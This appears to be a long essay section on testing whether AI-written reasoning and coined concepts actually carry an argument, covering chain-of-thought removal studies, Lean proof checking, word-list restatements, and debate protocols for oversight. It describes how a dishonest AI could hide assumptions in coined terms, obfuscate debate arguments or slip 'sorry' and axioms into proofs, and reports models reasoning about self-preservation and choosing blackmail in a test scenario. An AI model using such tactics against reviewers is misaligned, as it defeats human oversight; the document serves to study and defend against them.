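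In Laplace's case, the posit is that compression squeezes a latent fluid out of the air. This implies a weaker claim, that air gets warmer if we compress it before heat can escape. The weaker claim is enough for his calculation, and we can see this without any later physics. There is some evidence that people at the time could think this way. In a 1783 memoir on heat, Laplace and Antoine Lavoisier declined to choose between the view that heat is a fluid and the view that it is the motion of particles, and pointed out that some of their principles held on either view.

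Vickers's method is in effect the search for a weakest substitute, and it also depends on someone thinking of the weaker claim. A reviewer of an AI system's argument, like a physicist in 1816, has no later science to consult and so needs a method that works without hindsight.

### Readers who never removed anything

None of the participants in the psychological experiments ran a removal test. The researchers made the deletions, and the participants rated what they saw. In some experiments, each participant saw explanations both with and without neuroscience. The 2024 meta-analysis found a larger effect in those experiments than in ones where each participant saw only one kind (0.28 against 0.18 standard deviations), so seeing both kinds evidently doesn't eliminate the effect. But these participants rated how satisfying they found the explanations, and nobody asked them whether a conclusion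 still followed without the addition. The follow-up questions in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments came closest to asking this, and they removed only part of the effect.

The experiments also didn't test concepts coined by an AI system. The invented words were labels for odd behaviour or stray jargon in an explanation of a few sentences, and all of them were designed to add nothing. The experiments therefore measure how often people credit a concept that does nothing, but not how often they dismiss an unfamiliar concept that the argument needs.

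Researchers could study both mistakes by writing arguments like versions A to D of the water-plant case, in which they know what the coined term contributes, and asking engineers to classify them. Half the engineers would work unaided, and half would first delete the term, replace it with X and write out the bridging claims. If the second group caught more relabelled assumptions but also rejected more sound abbreviations, the tests would have made the engineers more suspicious without making them more accurate.

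## Does removing a reasoning step show what an AI model's answer depended on?

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a removal test, a researcher can delete or alter one step and ask for the answer again. Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in 2023, and others have since used them to estimate how much of a model's written reasoning affects its answers.

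### Logical and causal dependence

Removing a step can answer two questions. One is whether the conclusion still follows from what is left (logical dependence), which is what the deletion test asks. The other is whether the model still gives the same answer (causal dependence). A step can matter in one way and not the other:

| | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
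| **The conclusion no longer follows** | A step that corrects a sign error in earlier working | A medical fact that the model knows anyway |
| **The conclusion still follows** | A last line that states the answer, below working that already gives it | A second calculation of a figure that was already right |

In the table, a conclusion "follows" if a reader could reach it from the remaining text without redoing the missing work. This sense is looser than the one in the deletion test. By a strict standard, the answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question alone, so every step of the working is decorative, as Boolos's concepts were.

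The examples come from real experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which a model had put a point in the wrong place because of a sign error. The step that found the error raised the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from about 52 to 94 percent. The medical fact is from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026). Claude Opus identified a chemotherapy drug and then stated how it works, and it gave the same answer when the researchers deleted the statement about how the drug works.

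Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small models correct working with a wrong answer on the last line, and they usually adopted the wrong answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that calculated the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, and then worked out the decimal again. The repeated calculation had almost no effect on its answer.

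Someone judging an argument needs to ask whether its conclusion depends logically on its steps. If the valve in version B of the controller argument keeps chlorine within limits, the argument is good even if the AI system had reached the answer "safe" before it wrote about the valve.

Anyone judging a model needs to ask what its answers causally depend on. Suppose the operators want the model to approve the next hundred controllers without anyone reading its arguments. If it would have written "safe" whatever the simulation log contained, its approval is worthless, however good this argument is. People who read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions have the same concern, because reasoning that doesn't affect a model's behaviour is a poor guide to it.

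### The True Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues measure causal dependence with what they call the True Thinking Score. For each step s, they do the following:

1. Cut off the chain of thought after s, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model now gives the answer it reached with its full reasoning.
2. Repeat this with s altered. If s contains numbers, shift them up or down by 1, 2 or 3. If it doesn't, delete s.
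3. Shift the numbers in all the earlier steps as well, and repeat both measurements.

Let C be the earlier steps, let C′ and s′ be the altered versions, and let P(C, s) be the probability of the model's answer after C and s. The score is the average of two differences:

TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| )

The difference on the left is large if the model depends on s even when the earlier steps are intact, and the one on the right is large if s can lead the model to its answer when the earlier steps are wrong. This is meant to detect redundant steps, which seem to have no effect when a researcher deletes them one at a time. Suppose a step checks a result by a second method, and altering it lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.80 to 0.10 when they are not. The step then scores (0.01 + 0.70)/2, or about 0.36.

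The best-known result comes from testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues also found many low scores and a few high ones on easier mathematics and commonsense questions. They tested two other small models as well, based on Llama and Nemotron.

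The 2.3 percent figure leaves out most of the redundant steps that the score was designed to detect. For a step to score above 0.7, the two differences must add up to more than 1.4, so each must be greater than 0.4. A step that makes no difference when the earlier steps are intact cannot score above 0.5. The 6.4 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how many steps matter.

The score is probably also too low for early steps. Because the model has to answer immediately after s, it can't use the rest of its working. A step that sets up an equation may be essential to everything that follows, but if the model still can't answer at that point, both differences will be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues do find that later steps score higher on average. They describe the score as approximate and accept that it may miss some ways a step can affect an answer.

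Still, the score seems to correspond to something inside the models. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and calculated the average difference in activations between steps that scored above 0.9 and steps that scored zero. They added this difference to the activations for steps with planted errors that a model had been ignoring. On AIME problems, this made the Qwen-based model change its correct answer in up to 55.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent when they added a random vector of the same size.

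Thinking Machines' *True-Thinking Score (TTS)* describes a replication by that AI company on three other models, using 50 problems each from a collection called MATH-500 instead of AIME:

| Model | Steps per problem | Scored 0.7 or more | Scored 0.005 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.7 | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.1 | 3.0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.3 | 5.0% | 35.1% |

The company concludes that larger models' reasoning is less decorative. But if we multiply the number of steps by the share that scored highly, we get about 0.6 high-scoring steps per problem for the smallest model, 0.8 for the middle one and 0.6 for the largest. The largest model wrote about as many high-scoring steps as the smallest, but fewer of the others.

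These percentages also depend on how researchers divide the text into steps. In the replication, between 36 and 57 percent of self-checking steps scored near zero, compared with 12 to 21 percent for two of the original models. Thinking Machines attributes the difference to its shorter steps, since "Wait, let me re-check" could count as a step without the calculation that followed.

### Removing one sentence at a time

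Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 frontier models, including closed ones whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, solving arithmetic word problems, sorting news by topic, and answering questions about medicine, science and common sense, although not every model did all six. For each answer, the researchers removed one sentence of the reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked again. They call the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer "necessity":

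| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write decorative reasoning, and that the exceptions were trained on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. I doubt both conclusions.

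The low scores may only show that the models could answer without the reasoning. The prompt repeated the question, and it doesn't take several sentences of analysis to see that a film review reading "very, very slow" is negative. When the researchers invented reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28 and 35 percent in three models that had seemed to ignore their reasoning.

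The researchers argue that redundant reasoning can't explain the low scores. If a model has k separate routes to its answer, they say, removing one step can change the answer at most 1/k of the time, so GPT-5.4's 0.1 percent would require at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But their inequality gives an upper limit on k, so a necessity of 0.1 percent is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. In version B of the controller argument, having two sufficient reasons made every sentence look unnecessary.

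The high scores are also suspect. When o4-mini saw a film review with just one sentence of its reasoning, it repeated its original answer only 1.6 percent of the time. With two possible answers, guessing would have matched about half the time. The researchers' program probably couldn't read an answer in many of the replies, and the removal test would count those replies as changed answers. The researchers did find one fault of this kind on news topics, and correcting how their program read those answers lowered Claude Opus's necessity score from 73 to 3.5 percent.

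The evidence about training is also partly circular. The researchers classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as a model without this kind of training based on its behaviour, but the training was supposed to explain that behaviour. Its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model.

Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* reports far less decorative reasoning in eleven frontier models. In about a fifth of trials, a model kept its answer after the researcher planted an error in its reasoning or deleted a step, even though it could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Because these results differ so much, no single figure can describe how much AI reasoning is decorative.

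### Reasoning that matters only as a whole

Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 percent of the arithmetic problems when it reasoned step by step and 2 percent when it answered directly. It clearly needed its reasoning, yet removing one sentence of that reasoning changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and suggest that the model benefits from the structure of its reasoning rather than the content. A simpler explanation is that the sentences repeat much of the same information, so the model can still reach its answer when one is missing.

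Experiments that remove all the reasoning support this. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased the entire chain of thought of several open models on MATH-500 and AIME problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the words and word fragments lowered it as much as erasing everything, so the models needed the content of the sentences.

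He and colleagues also explain why some tasks require written reasoning. A model processes its input through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a piece of text, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The researchers trained small models to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, where each product depends on the last. With a chain of thought, the models solved sequences of every length tested. When the researchers erased it, accuracy fell to chance.

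A model can therefore need a step to write the rest of its reasoning but not to give its answer once the reasoning is complete. If we delete the third line of a long multiplication after someone has finished it, they can still read the result off the last line, even though they may have needed the third line to get there. Most of the tests above remove steps from finished text, so they show little about how the model produced that text.

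Many steps also come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. They found that models typically move from changing guesses to a stable answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step. Later steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping models once the answer was stable shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no effect on performance.

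### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

These experiments require many runs of a model, so it would be convenient if someone could pick out the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested whether AI judges can. They define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much an action improves the expected result:

advantage = (chance of the final answer with the step) − (chance of the final answer just before it)

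They estimated each chance by having the model continue from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95 percent confident that it changed the chance by more than 0.1. In the responses they used to test the judges, only about 2 percent of steps were consequential.

A reasoning step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage, meaning that it doesn't change the model's chance of success. In Du and colleagues' example, a model evaluates a logical formula by first working out one part of it. The final result depends on that part, but a strong model would have worked it out anyway.

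The researchers asked judge models to rate the advantage of every step from the text alone. They scored the ratings with a measure that equals 1 if a judge ranks every consequential step above all the others. Random ranking would score about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. A perfect judge could not score 1, because the 50 continuations give only a rough estimate of each step's importance. To find a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers tested how well estimates from half of the continuations predicted the labels from the other half. The ceiling was about 0.5 to 0.65.

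Larger judges did better than chance, but the best scored only about a ninth of the ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Training models for the task raised scores to between 0.18 and 0.32 for responses that ended in a wrong answer, but scores reached only 0.065 to 0.10 for responses that ended in a correct one. The wrong answers may have been easier partly because models often produce them suddenly at the end, so a judge can do fairly well by picking the last step. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

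In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared a model's reasoning text with its activations. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without it. They used only mathematics problems that the models needed reasoning to solve, and removed steps that stated the answer or came after the model had enough to find it.

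The researchers then looked for a small sufficient set of steps by deleting steps for as long as the model could still answer correctly. When they used activations to choose the deletion order, 18 to 31 percent of the steps remained. When they used an order suggested by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the text, 31 to 43 percent remained. Deleting steps in a random order left smaller sets than Gemini's order in all ten combinations of model and problem set.

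Nikankin and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that predicts something from a model's activations, to tell important steps from removable ones. It was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it needed only the activations up to the end of the step. Gemini was right at most 60 percent of the time. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers trained it on labels derived from activations and gave Gemini no training. But text classifiers trained on the same labels also did worse than the probe. The researchers conclude that models encode the importance of a step before they write the steps that use it. An operator who has only the AI system's written argument can't use the probe.

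AI judges are better at the logical question. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 math solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible one that didn't follow. Given that step and the ones before it, three AI judges rejected it 83 to 95 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate but also rejected 30 percent of correct steps, while the other two rejected 10 to 11 percent.

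The judges did much worse with whole solutions. They identified the faulty step 56 to 68 percent of the time and reported errors in 40 to 55 percent of solutions that had none. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70 percent of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. Like the people who assumed that jargon filled the gaps in an explanation, they overrated text that read smoothly. An operator using an AI judge should therefore ask about one step at a time and ask separately what is missing.

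### Steps that return and edits that don't fit

If a researcher removes a reasoning step and lets the model continue, the model may write the same thing again. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how often this happens in an invented scenario where some models threaten to reveal an employee's affair. The reasoning often includes sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics. The researchers removed a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated the process whenever a sentence with similar content appeared later. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of removals needed to keep its content out.

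Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, and their absence hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to get rid of and had a larger effect. In a simpler test that removed each sentence only once, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

A researcher's edits may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage the model from choosing blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other reasoning had little effect. They then had the model continue from the same point many times and used a continuation that expressed the same kind of doubt. This had a much larger effect, and in some cases the model stopped choosing blackmail altogether. A researcher who tried only handwritten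 sentences might have concluded that doubts make no difference to the model.

Garcia found a simpler problem in standard mathematics tests. Worked solutions in these tests usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points with that line in place, but by only 4 points without it. Most of the last third's apparent importance therefore came from the line that stated the answer. The effect shrinks in larger models. When the last line contradicted correct working, a 32-billion-parameter model followed that line only about 1 percent of the time.

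A line that states the answer can also make the other steps look unimportant, because a model can copy the answer from that line even when the other steps are removed or corrupted. Garcia recommends that researchers check whether the solutions state the answer, test the model on the question alone, and corrupt every part of the solution before drawing conclusions about any one part.

### From steps to concepts

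All these experiments remove or alter steps, not concepts. A concept such as basin coherence can appear in twenty steps, so deleting one step leaves it in the other nineteen. Deleting every sentence that contains the name isn't enough, because the AI system may express the same idea as "the way its responses hang together". Macar and colleagues come closest to removing a concept when they keep a sentence's content out of all later reasoning, but they start from single sentences and didn't study coined terms. Benzmüller and colleagues added and withheld definitions when they tested programs on Boolos's problem, but those programs search for formal proofs and don't write arguments in ordinary language.

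To test concepts directly, researchers could give models the same kind of arguments as in the experiment proposed for engineers, built like versions A to D. Some of the controllers should be unsafe, so that a model can't succeed by always answering "safe". For each argument, they would record how often the model reaches each verdict under six conditions:

- with its reasoning unchanged
- with the concept's content kept out of all the reasoning, including paraphrases, by having the model rewrite any sentence that expresses it
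- with a meaningless symbol in place of the name, as in the placeholder test
- with a weaker definition in place of the original
- with an equally long passage about something else removed
- with no reasoning at all

If the verdict changed when a symbol replaced the name, the model had probably been relying on the associations of the words "basin coherence". If it changed only when the content was removed, the model had been using the content. Removing an unrelated passage would show how much of any change came merely from altering the text. The researchers would also check whether the conclusion followed from the remaining text in each condition, so they could place each concept in one of the four cells of the table above.

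The experiment would need many runs. If a model answers "safe" about half the time, 100 answers per condition can't reliably reveal a difference of less than about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 answers per condition, the limit falls to about 4 points.

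## How much of the testing can a reviewer do without understanding the concept?

A reviewer needs to understand least when the argument is a formal proof whose conclusion uses only base vocabulary, as the Riemann hypothesis does. If a proof checker accepts the proof and the reviewer accepts the axioms it uses, the conclusion can't depend on an assumption hidden in a concept the proof introduces.

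OpenAI's models produced a proof like this in October 2026. It settles the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* reports that the models generated the final proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day, and that OpenAI has published both versions. Because the conjecture is older than the proof, specialists in waves can understand the conjecture without learning any concept that the models may have coined.

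Understanding the proof is a separate job, and mathematicians can rely on the theorem before that job is done. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as raw research data and says the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### Concepts coined inside a checked proof

A Lean definition is an abbreviation that the checker can unfold, so it is conservative. A bridging claim normally needs a proof of its own.

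Suppose the AI system tried to write version A in Lean. Defining basin coherence would be easy, but nobody could prove the bridging claim from the 500 runs. The AI system could declare the claim as an axiom. It could leave the proof unfinished with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean treat the claim as proved for now. Or it could add the claim to the theorem as a condition, so the theorem would become "if every basin-coherent controller is safe, then this controller is safe".

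The command "#print axioms" exposes both the axiom and the unfinished proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that it lists every axiom a theorem relies on, including those inherited from other theorems. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms, and any "sorry" appears in it as "sorryAx". The editor's marks beside a proved theorem are not enough, because they appear even when the theorem relies on another whose proof is unfinished. The command doesn't list conditions, so the reviewer has to look for those in the theorem's statement.

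The same guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends checking them with a stricter tool called comparator. Someone the reviewer trusts first writes the theorem's statement, without a proof, in a separate file. The tool then checks that the AI system's file proves exactly that statement, with the same definitions and no unexpected axioms. It can also run several independently written checkers. The remaining risks are a fault in Lean's logic, in the tool, or in all the checkers at once, or a mistake in the trusted statement.

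Concepts coined in a checked proof can still be bad. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an expert review of a formalisation that an AI agent had largely written. Definitions were the formalisation's weakest part. The agent had coined dozens, many too specific or unnecessary, and it hardly improved them after the review. The theorem is still true, but these definitions make the work harder for other people to build on.

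### Concepts coined in the theorem's statement

A checker confirms that a statement has a proof, whatever the statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. If the AI system proved "the controller has basin coherence", the operators would learn nothing about chlorine until they understood the definition. A theorem that the controller is "safe" would be no better if the AI system had defined "safe" as "passed the 500 runs".

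A reviewer therefore has to understand every term in a theorem's statement and every term in the definitions of those terms, all of which software can find. Reservoir lists a tool, gonzalgo, that takes a definition and separates the theorems that use it in their statements from those that use it only in their proofs. If a coined concept occurs only in proofs, the reviewer doesn't need to understand it. This can save a lot of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of AI-generated mathematics with an index of its main results, so that anyone checking the translation into Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

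Those few statements deserve care, because experts often get them wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

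A familiar symbol can mislead as badly as a coined one. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) reports that an AI agent used a symbol intended to mean "can be differentiated any number of times". In Lean's mathematical library it means "analytic", a stronger condition, so the theorem covered fewer functions than its author intended. Neither the agent nor the mathematician working with it noticed the error in ten days. Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain the library, found it in the only line he had checked.

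An AI system can also remove a definition's content. Of the seven AI translations that compiled in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), one had the placeholder "sorry" instead of its central definition, and another made the original theorem's event and probability measure trivial.

One safeguard is to have somebody write a second statement without seeing the first. *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a LessWrong post, announced an AI-written Lean proof about "natural latents", a recently coined concept in the study of abstraction. A reader had already formalised the same conjecture without AI. With a little extra code to connect the two versions, the AI's proof also proved the reader's statement. Two people are unlikely to make the same slip, though they can still share a misunderstanding.

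Even when the statement is right, the checker verifies only the formal proof, not the written argument that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model replaced this with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but a reader who thought Lean had checked the written proof would have believed a false factorisation.

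Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5. The code's result is weaker and comes from a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A reviewer therefore can't determine whether the paper's proof depends on a concept by testing the Lean proof, which may not use that concept.

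### A working order for the tests

Formalisation is getting faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In November 2026, the company's researchers said they could now do it in 30 hours. But Lean still can't check premises about pumps and sensors.

For an argument in ordinary language, the reviewer can start by recording what is in dispute and then run the tests that need the least knowledge first:

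| Step | What it requires | What happens to version A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the conclusion and the disputed assumption in base vocabulary | Knowledge of the dispute | An operator writes, "Success in the simulator carries over to kinds of disturbance nobody has simulated" |
| 2. Find every sentence that uses the concept | Text matching, plus an AI system to find paraphrases | A search finds three sentences |
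| 3. Delete those sentences | Logic | Not caught: the conclusion no longer follows, so the concept isn't decorative |
| 4. Give each occurrence of the name its own symbol | Text matching and logic | Anyone careful catches it if the name changes meaning between premises |
| 5. Demand a restatement in base vocabulary | An AI system to write it, text matching to check the words, and logic or a proof checker to confirm that the conclusion follows | The AI system has to write, "Every controller that passes the 500 runs is safe" |
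| 6. Compare the restatement with the disputed assumption | Base vocabulary | An operator catches it |
| 7. Try weaker and familiar substitutes | Logic and some subject knowledge | An engineer finds that the runs support only a claim about simulated kinds of disturbance |
| 8. Look for evidence for whatever the argument still needs | Subject knowledge | An engineer finds none |

An operator can catch version A at step 6 without ever having thought about basin coherence as a property of controllers. The operator needs to know what chlorine limits and simulated disturbances are, and must have written down the disputed assumption early enough to recognise it. An engineer might object sooner, but the operator doesn't have to wait for one.

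Version D passes the first six steps because its restatement is a new claim. Rewriting can't show whether the engineers' readings and tests support that claim, so a reviewer who can't judge the evidence needs someone who can.

### Restating an argument from a fixed word list

The taboo technique bars particular words, and the reviewer has to spot any replacements. A fixed word list instead bars every word that isn't on it. The operators might allow the two thousand most common English words, numbers, and forty terms from their own manuals, such as "chlorine", "sensor" and "dose". A simple program can then reject a restatement that contains anything else.

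The operators should settle the list before they see the argument. They should leave out approving words such as "reliable" and "representative", or give each a fixed meaning. If "safe" is on the list, its entry should give its meaning in the conclusion, so the AI system can't use the word to mean a good simulation record.

The program checks only the words, so somebody still has to confirm that the conclusion follows from the restatement and the remaining premises. Anyone can confirm that if the restatement is "every controller that passes is safe" and the log shows that this controller passed. A three-page restatement is harder to check, and the reviewer may ask another AI system to judge whether the conclusion follows, or to repair an argument that has become unreadable without its coined term.

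AI judges are useful but limited, and they do best with one inference at a time. Using several judges is less of a safeguard than it seems. If two judges each miss 10 percent of faulty steps, both will miss only 1 percent if their mistakes are independent, but still 10 percent if they always miss the same steps. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system that translates textbooks into Lean, warns that reviewer models can fail in correlated ways. The system's developers therefore used such models only to sort cases and had a human expert check every statement they meant to prove.

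### Debate between AI systems

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a way to get help from two AI systems without having to trust either. The systems argue about an answer and keep breaking the question into smaller ones until they reach one that a human can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

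A debate about version A could end in a similar way. The critic would attack the bridging claim and mention false sensor readings. The defender might reply that the simulator covers them. An operator could check this by searching the log, and would need to understand sensor readings but not basin coherence.

The weakness of debate is the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

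For an example from arithmetic, suppose Alice, an AI system, asserts that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob, her opponent, can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't give its factors. Alice splits her assertion into 1,000 claims, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range below the number's square root. Exactly one claim is false, and to identify it Bob would have to narrow down where the factor is, which no published method can do in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. If he guesses, he will be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and the debate will move to a range where Alice is right.

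A dishonest debater can do this in many places in an argument full of coined terms. For example, the AI system could define "basin coherence" through hundreds of conditions on the controller, each of which would take weeks to check.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift the task of finding the flaw to the prover, Alice. She breaks the question into claims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither of them can locate an error, Bob wins.

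In the example of the large number, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9 percent. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a claim and argues that Bob's figure is too low, she will usually be right, but only by a tenth of a percentage point, which gains her almost nothing.

The paper proves two guarantees:

- An honest prover can always win if she can break the question into solvable parts in a stable way. Stable means, roughly, that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly affect whether the original claim is true.
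- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computation than she does. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

The drawback is that the method rejects some good arguments. Even if Alice's number were prime, Bob could still rate each of the 1,000 claims at 99.9 percent. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 37 percent (0.999 to the power 1,000), and at 99 percent each it would be about 1 in 23,000. An argument that needs a thousand uncertain claims to be true at once is therefore unstable, and Alice would lose if she used it. For prime numbers she could find another argument, because mathematicians know how to write short certificates of primality that are easy to check. An argument that a controller is safe may have no stable version, even if the controller is safe.

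The guarantees also assume that both a true and a false answer have a proof that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgment. The human must answer the small questions at the end correctly, and training must bring both AI systems close to their best strategies. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the authors corrected in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

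For an unfamiliar concept, the assumption about human answers matters most. If the debate ends with the question "is this subsystem basin-coherent?", the operators can't answer it and the guarantees no longer apply. The operators could require every question that reaches them to pass the word list. The debaters would then have to keep breaking the argument down until the questions were about chlorine, sensors and doses, though this might rule out some sound arguments that nobody can break down that far.

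This is a mathematical result, and a company would still have to show that trained systems behave as the theory assumes. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar protocol in production.

### Judges who expect the AI system to be right

Human judges make systematic mistakes that the theory leaves out. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who evaluated a model's answers after learning that it was usually but not always right.

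Their first study gave 192 people questions that were hard to answer without specialist knowledge. The model, a version of GPT-4, answered 75 percent of them correctly, so people could have scored 75 percent by accepting its answers. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which should have made them consider that it might be wrong. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

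In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and checked them online. One group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. An operator who spends an afternoon looking into basin coherence may likewise become more convinced without finding any evidence.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. They concluded that the people probably did well partly because they knew some answers that the model didn't, and could defer to it on the rest. That strategy fails with a newly coined concept, because the reviewer has no independent knowledge of it. The two studies used a model from 2023, and today's models argue much better, which could make reviewers'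 judgments worse. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments in which a model argued for an answer that was wrong in half the cases, and judges became less accurate as the model grew stronger.

The operators can reduce the bias by hiding the AI system's verdict from the reviewer. One person could prepare single inferences, with X in place of the coined term, and another could judge them without knowing whether the full argument ends in "safe" or "unsafe". They could also test the reviewer by mixing in some arguments with known faults. If the reviewer approves most of these, the operators shouldn't rely on that person's judgment to approve controllers.

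### Assumptions that survive the tests

Even an unbiased reviewer can miss an assumption that moves from one term to another during the tests. If the AI system replaces "basin coherence" with "dynamic integrity", a fixed list of permitted words catches the new term as long as either word is not on the list, but it doesn't catch a label made of permitted words, such as "steady type". To catch such labels, the reviewer can replace every repeated phrase that describes the controller with a symbol. If the argument then fails, it depended on more than the phrase's ordinary meaning, and the reviewer can ask for a definition and start again at step 2.

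An assumption can also be spread over several terms. Suppose the AI system coins a second one, "phase closure", and argues:

1. Every controller that passes the 500 runs is basin-coherent.
2. Every basin-coherent controller is phase-closed.
3. Every phase-closed controller is safe.

A reviewer who tests basin coherence alone will find that it contributed "every controller that passes is phase-closed", which sounds like a technical finding and doesn't match the disputed assumption. Testing phase closure alone gives "every basin-coherent controller is safe", which doesn't match it either. The reviewer has to remove both terms at once to get "every controller that passes is safe", which does match.

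Two coined terms can also hide the assumption if both contain it. If each term can support the conclusion on its own, both seem unnecessary when tested one at a time, like the two reasons in version B. A reviewer may then believe that the conclusion rests on the familiar premises that remain.

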